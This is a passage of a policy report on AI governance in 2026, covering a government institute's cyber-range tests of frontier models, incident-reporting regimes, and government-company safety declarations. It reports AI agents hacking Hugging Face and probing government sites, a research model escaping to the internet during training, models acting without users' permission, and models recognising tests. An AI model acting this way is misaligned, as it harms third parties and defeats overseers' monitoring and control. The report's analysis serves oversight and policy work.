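A fault in AISI's infrastructure cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's best run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some headlines used these figures, although they were not typical. Twelve successes in twelve runs leave some uncertainty about the real success rate, since a model that succeeded 78% of the time would succeed in twelve runs in a row about once in twenty (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). But the success rate is clearly high, and the gap between these models and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released only in July, is too large to be luck.

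AISI reported that both Astra models had done original security research, forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools. It had not seen this in its ranges before. It concluded that the results support OpenAI's own "Critical" rating for both models.

The institute also acknowledged limits to the test. Zero Energy had automated defences but no security staff watching the network, so the result doesn't show whether a model could avoid detection or do lasting damage. The network was smaller than most companies', with no cloud systems and no real users. AISI notes that a small network has fewer ways in but is also simpler to navigate. The models had no internet access, which an actual attacker would have.

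A mistake in the setup also helped the models by giving them more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no login details. Their position was much like that of an attacker who already has a foothold, so the test is better evidence of how models move through a network than of how they first get in. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version.

AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra four days before its release. OpenAI told The Guardian that it had launched the model with tighter safeguards for higher-risk cyber requests and extra checks on customers who want fewer restrictions. The public learned of the test result two weeks after the release. AISI had paused its most dangerous cyber tests from August until the end of September, so it probably tested GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy after that model's release in September.

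An accident in the institute's own work caused the pause. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that agents in a cyber test had taken sustained action against real people, beyond their assigned task. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, CyberScoop reports, so this was not an escape. Before resuming, AISI tightened control over internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them. These precautions seem necessary, but a test with no internet access is less like a real attack.

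The range may soon be of little use for measuring progress. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected it to "hold for a lot longer". If every new model passes a test, the results can no longer show which model is more dangerous. AISI took five months to build the range, but running it was cheap. All twelve GPT-6.2 Astra runs cost roughly $2,000 in total, if the median cost per run is representative. An institute in this position lacks skilled test designers more than money for computing.

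### The international network and the problem of comparable results

AISI intends to test other companies' models on Zero Energy, but until it does, nobody can compare them with OpenAI's on that test. Comparing results between countries is even harder because institutes may use different tests, languages and scoring rules.

In November 2024, governments created the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco to work on model testing. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the British institute took over as coordinator.

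The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first joint exercise, which they presented at the San Francisco meeting. They tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, several languages, and whether it invented facts when working from a given text. The exercise showed that small differences in method could change the same model's scores.

Two laboratories can report very different results for the same model if they score it differently. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three out of ten attempts at The Last Ones. One laboratory might report the average, 30%. Another might count the model as capable if it succeeds at least once in ten attempts, and a model with a 30% success rate would pass that test about 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). Both would be accurate, but a minister who saw only the two numbers could think the laboratories had tested very different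 models. Laboratories therefore have to agree on how to score attempts, as well as how long a model may work, how much computing it may use and what tools it has.

Singapore's institute led a second exercise in early 2025, which tested safeguards in ten languages, including English, French, Mandarin, Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu. Participants gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to make the model break its rules. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm.

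Testers often use a second AI model to judge whether an answer is harmful, since people can't read thousands of answers quickly. In the exercise, this AI judge agreed with human reviewers more in some languages than in others. A low score in one language could therefore reflect weak safeguards, a poor translation or an unreliable judge, and testers have to check a sample by hand to find out which.

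A third exercise, in 2025, moved on to agents. Singapore's institute led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the British institute led the part on cybersecurity. The participants focused more on test methods than on the models' scores, because agent tests were still too immature for firm comparisons.

The network now works mainly on the science of measurement, as its new name suggests. This is useful because governments can't agree on a common risk threshold until they agree on how to measure the risk. But the joint exercises have used models that were already available, so they have not given any member an early view of a new one. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, does not appear among the participants in the second and third exercises. A Kenyan or Australian official who wants to know about an unreleased model still depends on what the developer,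 or the British or American institute, chooses to share.

### Short tests, suspicious models and internal use

Four days is a short time to examine a model that needs about 15 hours for one attempt. Twelve attempts would take about 185 hours in sequence, so AISI must have run several at once. Running attempts in parallel works for a range that already exists, but it does not help when testers notice something odd on the third day and need to design a new experiment.

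AISI treats its results as "a floor, not a ceiling". A success proves that the model can do the task under the conditions of the test, but a failure may only mean that it needed more time. AISI says GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with a larger budget or different instructions. The principle is sound, but a company with a launch date may be tempted to treat the testers' failure to find an ability as proof that the model lacks it. The institutes can also keep testing after release, as the 2024 American agreements allow, but by then customers already have access to any dangerous ability.

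Testing is also harder when models recognise that they are being tested. According to Forkast, Apollo Research found signs of this in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples when the model was set to reason at length. The real share could be higher, because a model may recognise a test without showing it.

How much it matters that a model may recognise a test depends on what the test measures. A model can hide an ability by failing on purpose, but if it breaks into a network, it has shown that it can. The Zero Energy successes are therefore convincing even if both models knew that the company was invented. Alignment tests are much more vulnerable, because a model that obeys its instructions during a test may always do so or may be doing so because it thinks somebody is watching, and its behaviour looks the same either way.

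Testers have two main ways to deal with this. They can make the test more like ordinary work, as OpenAI did when it simulated GPT-6 Astra's behaviour with more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding agent. They can also read the model's reasoning for signs of suspicion, which is one reason AISI checks how easily people can monitor it. The second method may become harder to use. AISI found GPT-6 Astra more opaque than earlier models. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety group Redwood Research, has warned that more reasoning in a form nobody can read could destroy this kind of monitoring, according to Forkast. Evaluators would then have to judge a model by its actions alone.

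Most of these arrangements also start too late to cover internal use. The American order calls for a preview before public release, and AISI's cyber test of GPT-6.2 Astra began a week before the model's release. By then, a developer's own staff may have used a model for months, with fewer restrictions than any customer. Regular contact, which AISI has had with OpenAI since 2025, helps because testers who already know the company's tools can start sooner. An agreement could also give the institute access on the day staff begin using a model, which would allow more than a few days for testing. The developer would have to share a less finished product, and the institute would need security good enough to protect it.

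## Reporting serious incidents to governments

Government institutes mostly test models shortly before release. Many failures happen earlier, during training, or much later, when no outside tester is watching. Governments will usually learn of these failures only if the developer reports them.

An incident report gives evidence of how a company's safeguards worked on a particular day. The policy reports that companies file with the OECD describe how safeguards ought to work, and companies can choose when to report and which examples to use. OpenAI could truthfully write in a policy report that it monitors its training runs, but its account of the incident on 20 September 2026 was more informative because it showed that the work continued for hours after the monitors had detected a problem. Incident reports are also urgent, since another developer may have the same weakness. But they can embarrass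 the company that files them, which gives it a reason to delay or to decide that the event was too minor to report.

### What a reporting rule has to settle

A reporting rule must define an incident in terms engineers can apply while they are still dealing with one. If the definition requires injury or damage, governments will hear about accidents but get few warnings, while a definition that covers every odd action by a model will bring them more reports than they can read.

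The rule must also specify when the deadline starts to run. One of Anthropic's test models submitted a visa application through the US State Department's website in May 2026 and 19 more in August. The company discovered this in late September and told the department on 8 October, according to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. A ten-day deadline counted from the first application would have passed by mid-June at the latest. Counted from discovery, it would have fallen in early October. Counting from discovery is fairer, but it favours companies that don't search thoroughly for incidents.

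A short deadline gives other people time to protect themselves but means the report will have few details, so it helps to ask for a brief notice first and a full report later. The report should go to a named office with staff who can understand it and act on it. Companies will write more freely if they know who else will read the report. Governments also need a way to warn each other, because a model trained in one country can cause harm in another.

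### Four systems compared

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | OECD common format | US task force statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary code, backed by a reporting duty in the AI Act | State law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation for large developers | None | Cites a memorandum of understanding but no statute |
| What counts | Serious harm or a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model | Four kinds of "critical safety incident", most of which require actual harm | Actual harm (an incident) or plausible future harm (a hazard) | "Incidents involving their models", with no definition |
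| Deadline | 2 days: critical infrastructure disrupted. 5 days: cybersecurity breach. 10 days: death. 15 days: serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None | "Immediately" |
| Recipient | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | California's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | Whichever body adopts the format | No office named |
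| Confidentiality | The AI Act's confidentiality rules | Exempt from the state's public records law | Left to the body that collects the reports | No general rule |

Under the EU Code, the reporting period starts when a company becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The company must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that. A company has longer to report a death than a power failure, probably because a failing power grid can still be saved, while it may take time to connect a death with a chatbot.

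The Code counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the AI Act's own definition does not list them. A company that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, could therefore argue that it need not report a breach that caused none of the harms listed in the Act.

SB 53 has a much higher threshold. Theft of a model's parameters or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law limits that term to risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The only category that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

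This definition failed its first major test when California concluded that a July 2026 attack, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, did not meet the reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill gave developers 72 hours to report, and its definition included a model acting on its own, or a critical failure of controls, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Lawyers could have argued over "demonstrably", but the bill did not require anyone to be hurt before an incident had to be reported. New York's RAISE Act also sets a 72-hour deadline, which will apply from January 2027.

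*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (OECD, 2025) lists 29 pieces of information that a report can contain, seven of them mandatory. They cover what happened, who suffered harm and how badly, and what kind of AI system was involved. This format is separate from the OECD's questionnaire on company policies, and it does not require any company to report incidents. It would be most useful to regulators who already receive reports and want to compare them, since Californian and European reports on the same event could use the same categories.

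### The American statement of 9 October 2026

The White House's task force, formally the Super Intelligence Force, issued its statement after Anthropic told it about the visa applications and other incidents, including one in which an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. The task force's leaders told companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, and said the process "is not optional".

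The statement names no law that makes reporting compulsory. Its full text, which Curi and colleagues published, refers only to a memorandum of understanding with America's frontier developers. This is presumably the White House Accord of 29 September. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), six companies signed the accord and President Trump has called it "morally binding". The statement sets no penalties, and the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October. Andrew Ferguson, one of the task force's leaders, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers, but the statement does not invoke that power. Legally, then, the statement makes a firm demand based on a voluntary commitment, though a company that wants the government's goodwill may well comply.

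It is also unclear who should receive reports. Anthropic contacted the task force, which told the company to inform the affected organisations and the public. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, is to build a reporting system that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (successful attempts to get past a model's safeguards). Until it exists, each company has to work out whom to contact. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, found no sign that the project involves the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the federal body that normally helps companies deal with cyberattacks.

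The statement is addressed to "all SI companies", a wider group than the six that signed the accord. Companies that did not sign have made no commitment. News reports, including The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), described the demand as covering security incidents, but the text covers any incident involving a company's models. Read literally, the text would cover a chatbot giving someone bad medical advice.

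### OpenAI's incident in September 2026

On 20 September an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access during training and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

The public learned of the 20 September incident about five days later. On Friday 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing separate incidents from the summer, in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. News of the training pause followed within hours, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). OpenAI had warned the federal agencies involved in the summer incidents. It is unclear whether any government learned of the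 20 September incident before the public did.

Condon's account suggests that the company decided on the pause that Friday. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) says training had been suspended for 11 days up to 1 October, which means the pause began on 20 September. The accounts could both be right if OpenAI stopped one run immediately and widened the pause during the week. OpenAI had promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. News reports of the restart, such as Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), appeared around 24 October, about three weeks after training resumed.

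Under the EU Code, OpenAI would have had to send a first report by 25 September if the incident was a serious cybersecurity breach. Whether it qualifies is debatable, because there is no known data theft or damage. The company could also have argued that the AI Act does not yet apply to a research model, which remains unsettled.

California would probably not have required a report. Nobody was injured, and getting past a network restriction does not obviously count as deceiving the developer. The state had already decided that the far more serious Hugging Face attack fell below its threshold. If the incident had qualified, the report would have been due on 5 October.

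The event looks like a hazard in the OECD's terms, and OpenAI could have voluntarily described it in the common format. The American task force's demand would have covered the event but came 19 days too late.

The only deadline that plainly applied was one OpenAI had set for itself on 16 September, four days before the incident. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that the company would publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases involving other organisations can take longer. Counted from the incident, six business days ended on 28 September, so OpenAI met its target. Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, said the company had acted voluntarily because the industry had no common disclosure standards.

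### Incidents that go unreported

A company can only report incidents it has noticed, so a duty to monitor models would help. The six incidents that OpenAI disclosed on 16 September went back as far as October 2025, and in two of them models had uploaded material to public file-hosting sites without asking the user. OpenAI itself proposed a monitoring duty in August, when it asked California to require developers to watch models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI закликає Каліфорнію посилити законопроект про безпеку штучного інтелекту*. The company had opposed SB 53 before it passed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, links the change in position to the Hugging Face attack.

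Other companies may notice an incident and keep quiet. They would have more reason to report it if the penalties for concealment were heavier than those for the incident itself. Reports from outsiders also help. The independent evaluator Transluce said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to break into a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this when Condon wrote. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from the public as well as from developers.

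Most near misses do little or no harm, but they are often the best warning of a more serious incident. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report them confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate pilots. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days. A similar system for AI could give developers the same kind of protection, provided that it excluded deliberate violations and cases with victims.

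The volume of incidents is a harder problem. Companies and researchers were reportedly looking into tens of thousands of incidents in September, and no emergency office could read that many reports. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists how to sort incident information among the early choices that will shape California's system for years. A sensible system would have companies immediately report harm and any model that gets outside its test environment, and summarize lesser events monthly or quarterly. If the summaries used the OECD's categories, analysts could see whether a type of failure was becoming more common.

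**Internal use.** Customers cannot report problems with a model that only its developer uses. SB 53 partly deals with this by requiring large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but these are not incident reports. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed that companies also tell the federal government how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Officials who knew which internal systems were writing code or running experiments would know much better what to ask about when something went wrong. The simplest way to cover internal incidents is to define an incident so that it does not depend on whether the model is on sale.

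A useful incident report may reveal trade secrets about an unreleased model, details of a customer's network or a weakness that other attackers could exploit. California's SB 53 keeps the full reports confidential and requires the state to publish an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027. This is a reasonable compromise for technical details, but a year is too long to wait for the basic facts. A regulator could publish the date, the type of event and the harm within days, and withhold the rest until the company had fixed the weakness.

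Confidentiality also affects whether victims report. On 12 November the American task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). The 2015 law that protects companies from certain lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats was then close to expiring. Without that protection, a bank's lawyers may well advise it not to report attacks.

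### Protection for employees who speak up

Sometimes the people who know about an incident disagree with the managers who decide whether to report it. Under OpenAI's September procedure, any employee can flag a suspected case and, if overruled, appeal to senior leadership. This is better than no procedure, but the appeal stays inside the company, and the leaders who hear it may be planning a product launch.

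SB 53 bars developers from punishing some employees for telling the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. The protection against punishment covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who works on data storage and finds that a model has been copying files might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected violations of the law, but an event can be alarming without breaking any law, as the Hugging Face case showed.

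Anyone can send information to the AI Office through the EU's secure channel, but legal protection for staff in the United States who do so is doubtful. A stronger rule would protect all employees and contractors, including those who report near misses, and would override confidentiality agreements when they write to a regulator. The receiving office would need technical staff as much as lawyers, so that officials could understand the reports.

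### Warnings between countries

None of the four systems reliably passes warnings between governments. California can pass reports to the federal government, but SB 53 sets up no route to foreign governments. The AI Office can alert EU member states. Other governments depend on diplomacy or on companies keeping their promises. *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Scott, 2026) describes one such promise, the early warnings in the Paris Call.

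Governments can quickly change how far they cooperate on AI. In September Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to share information on AI dangers, Condon reported. According to a Telegraph report carried by The Straits Times, the Trump administration was still asking American developers at about that time not to give Britain's testing institute early access to new models, but had dropped the request by 11 October. A working arrangement for governments to warn each other of serious incidents would need a duty officer in each country, an agreed list of events that justify a call, and permission to pass on a warning before anyone has settled who was to blame. The country where the harm occurs should not have to wait for the developer's home government to finish its investigation.

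## Declarations signed by governments and companies together

Governments that sign a declaration on AI by themselves can only ask companies to cooperate. In the autumn of 2026, several developers signed alongside heads of government. Their signatures put on record a promise from the people who control the models, though they do not make the text law. Ministers and journalists can quote that promise when something goes wrong. Governments can make promises in the same text, which companies can hold them to. A company that signs also gets public credit for taking safety seriously and probably some influence over the wording.

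### How to read a joint declaration

The verbs in a declaration matter most, and the same document often uses both "commits" and "recognises the importance". A company that "commits" to testing its models breaks a promise if it doesn't test them, while one that only "recognises the importance" of testing could cancel all its tests without contradicting itself.

Qualifying phrases can weaken even a firm verb. "Where appropriate" normally lets the company decide when its promise applies, and "consistent with existing practices" may let it carry on as before.

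A promise is easiest to check if it comes with a date, a measure of success and a body responsible for checking. It is hard to show that a company has broken a promise to "work on" its governance, because the company can always say that the work continues. If it promises to hire an auditor by 31 December, a journalist can ask on 1 January whether it has done so.

The table compares four texts from late 2026. Companies signed the White House accord and the Paris Call by name.

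| Text | Parties | Main promises | Deadlines | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September | Leaders of 20 states and the European Commission | None; it asks companies for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation | None | None; it asks UN members to explore an institution that could enable verification |
| White House accord, 29 September | The US president and six companies | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, board oversight | None at first; 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 added later | An auditor that each company hires and a committee of its own board |
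| Paris Call, 9 November | Nine governments and nine companies | Common evaluation framework, published findings, support for independent evaluators, shutdown mechanisms, information sharing | None | No body to monitor the declaration; it relies on national authorities and independent evaluators |
| Dumfries House Principles, 4 December | A British foundation, with contributors from companies, government and universities | Ten statements of values | None | None |

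### The demand from twenty states

The President of the Republic of Finland published the Call for Control, which asks companies to develop transparent safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release, and to give qualified independent evaluators "sufficient access to assess risks". It asks governments and regional organisations to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. It also asks UN members to explore creating an international institution.

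The leaders who signed did not commit to anything. The word "mandatory" is odd in a request to companies, since a company cannot make testing compulsory for its competitors. That would take a law, which the leaders did not promise to pass.

Seven weeks later, the Paris Call listed the Call for Control among the efforts it builds on. Five of the twenty states signed both: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. France, Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom signed the Paris Call but were not on the list published with the Call for Control, which remains open to other leaders.

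### What the Paris Call promises

President Emmanuel Macron hosted the Paris meeting on 9 November. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), about 50 people took part, many by video, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic.

The list that the Government of the Netherlands published on 10 November includes nine governments, the four above and the five that had also signed the Call for Control. The nine companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Press lists differ from this one. Stanciuc, writing the same day, counted six governments and ten companies, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and including the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions, but the United States, Google and Meta did not sign.

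Policy makers, researchers and developers "are committed to establishing" a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It would cover misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, as well as loss of control over a model. The wording is firm, but three large groups share the commitment and nobody is in charge of it, so it will be hard to say who is responsible if the framework is never established. The text says only that existing networks, including the one that links government testing institutes, can help to make results comparable.

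The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. This may be the most useful promise in the document, because outsiders currently struggle to compare one company's test results with another's. It is also fairly easy to check, since anyone can see whether the repository exists. The promise's value will depend on what counts as "non-sensitive", which the text does not define. A company could reasonably withhold instructions for getting past its safeguards, but it could also be tempted to withhold an embarrassing score. The text says only that the repository "could" include stress-test results, so the signatories have not promised to include them.

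Developers commit to supporting evaluation by qualified outsiders "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already gives an evaluator a few days with each new model could keep this promise without changing anything, and a company with no such arrangement could argue that its models do not pose enough risk to need one. Developers commit more plainly to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks.

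In another, much more strongly worded passage, the signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities set or recognise, with oversight by those authorities and independent evaluation. How much this requires of a company depends on which standards exist. In the EU, the AI Act and its Code of Practice provide some. Britain's testing institute has no enforcement power, and the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are based, is not a party. In a dispute about outside evaluation, a company would probably cite the weaker sentence, which deals specifically with developers.

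Developers commit to "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control", which the text explicitly extends to training and internal use. This is a step forward because most government testing begins shortly before release. It also addresses a problem seen in September, when OpenAI was slow to stop its runaway training run.

The promise to have a switch is not qualified by "where appropriate", but the text does not specify when a company has to use the switch or how quickly it must work. OpenAI says that it can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds, and the Paris Call could have set a similar time limit as a common standard. The words "within their control" also exclude copies of open-weight models that other people have downloaded. For open-weight models, developers only "acknowledge" the danger of abliteration, a technique that alters a model so that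 it stops refusing harmful requests.

The third part of the declaration opens with a commitment to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems, and calls rapid alerts "essential". The details are much weaker. The signatories "recognize the value" of classifying incidents in the same way, sharing timely information about serious ones, and "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". A government that learned of a dangerous incident and told nobody would be acting against the spirit of the text, but it would be hard to identify a specific duty it had broken.

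Governments make one firm promise of their own, to offer whistleblowers secure and confidential channels for raising concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation. They only "recognize the need" for laws that settle who is responsible when a model causes large-scale damage, including across borders.

The Paris Call omits the Call for Control's demands for mandatory testing and "sufficient access", but adds shutdown mechanisms and protection for whistleblowers. The companies may have made softer language a condition of signing, but the governments were also different, and France, Japan and Britain had not signed the tougher Call for Control either.

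### The dispute over the Paris Call's strength

The French safety group CeSIA objected that the declaration lacks enforcement. The text has no penalties, and Stanciuc notes that it also has no shared risk limits. The lack of shared limits matters even if every signatory complies. Suppose two companies run the same test, publish their results in the same format and find that their models are equally good at helping a novice make a pathogen. One could withhold its model while the other released its own, and both would have complied with the Paris Call. The Seoul commitments of 2024 had the same weakness, since each company chose its own risk threshold.

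The signatories argue that no state, company or international organisation can manage all these risks alone. They say common standards and clear responsibilities would build trust and allow more people to use AI safely. Macron said that AI posed "real risks to our collective security", and that everybody at the meeting had made commitments on independent evaluation, alerts and the responsibilities of developers.

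There is a reasonable case for agreeing on measurement first, because a common limit means little if companies measure the danger differently. A weaker text also brought in companies that might have refused a stricter one. But CeSIA's criticism is correct about the document as it stands. The case would be stronger if the signatories had set a date for the common framework, especially since the declaration refers to the "urgency" of tangible and immediate results.

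### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September, formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is much shorter, and all its safety commitments fall on the companies. President Trump signed it with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

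The companies agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent it from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

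This declaration is firmer than the Paris Call on outside checks. According to the wording in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), each company must "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", with no exception for when it considers doing so inappropriate.

The auditor's task, however, is only to establish whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. If a company designed its monitoring to check one in every hundred of a model's actions, an auditor could confirm that the system did so and give it a clean report. The auditor's task under the accord does not include judging whether one in a hundred is enough or whether the model is safe to release. The accord also sets no risk threshold.

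The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. According to the last part of the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law, but the companies are committed to them in any case (webindia123, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*, 2026).

Reactions to the accord depended largely on whether people saw it as a first step or a finished arrangement. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks welcomed it as a sign that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Basu described the accord as formalising self-regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation that tends to favour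 light regulation, considered it a positive step in many ways but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

### The December deadlines

The original accord had no dates. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates, and the White House published them that evening. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets out the schedule. Reports of the meeting list Elon Musk's SpaceX instead of his AI company, xAI, which the September reports listed.

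| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hired an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

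The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) reports that the companies must draft roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity by the end of December.

These dates make the accord far easier to check than the Paris Call, because each company either will or won't have an auditor by February. The first deadline gives the companies only four weeks, which is little time to choose an auditor when few are qualified. OpenAI has had independent evaluators working on site since November, so it may need to change very little.

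The schedule covers the start of the work, but as Stan notes, there is no deadline for an auditor to finish. Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the companies also have no deadline for putting the full safeguards into practice, and that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the controls should monitor. The published list does not require a company to release the auditor's findings, so the public might learn that an audit took place without learning what it found.

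News reports disagree about whether the deadlines are binding. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, says they are, but that the consequences of missing one are unknown. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor, the news site that first reported the dates, as calling the accord itself "nonbinding". The second description is more accurate because, as Faisal reports, the White House spoke of commitments the companies "will aim" to meet, which allows a company to miss a deadline without breaking its commitment.

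### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House, an estate in Scotland, in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that organises discussions on international affairs, then held confidential talks with participants and published ten principles on 4 December. The King marked the occasion with a reception at Buckingham Palace.

It is not clear that any company signed the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. But Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) describes people from those companies as contributors and does not list any signatories. In the same announcement, OpenAI's George Osborne said that the company welcomed the principles, which is less than signing them and much less than promising to follow them.

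The wording of the Dumfries House Principles would make compliance hard to judge. *Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026), in the Ghanaian newspaper the New Statesman, reproduces all ten headings. They include that AI "should be safe, honest, and transparent by design" and that power "should not be unaccountable". None of them names a company or a government as the party that has to act. The heading "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" could support either a pause in training or an ordinary round of tests before a launch.

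The guidance below the headings is more specific. According to Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), people should have a human to appeal to when AI plays a part in a very serious decision about them, such as one about their health or a court case. The guidance also mentions the need to protect children and vulnerable adults from manipulation. A critic could test a product against these points, but Thesis9 notes that no body is responsible for doing so.

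Ditchley says that it meant the principles to set out human values and limits against which people could judge their choices when AI presents new dilemmas, not to prescribe a regulatory system. The principles may do some good, particularly inside companies, where an employee who objects to a product could cite a text that the company had publicly welcomed. The document acknowledges "potential existential risks", according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who leads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, welcomed the principles but said that companies could not go on acting as if they alone decided what happens.

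Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, attended the reception and is planning a more formal agreement. He wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to negotiate a global deal on AI that leaders would ratify at a summit in Manchester in November 2027. He has warned that waiting until then would be too slow.

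## Whether companies have kept their commitments

The companies that signed the declarations of late 2026 have had little time to act on them. The promises developers made to the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024 are better evidence of whether companies keep their commitments. The largest developers have published evidence of keeping most of their White House commitments, but the average signatory has done so for only about half. Of the 20 companies that joined the Seoul commitments, eight had not published a full safety framework by December 2025, ten months after the deadline.

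### The White House commitments of 2023

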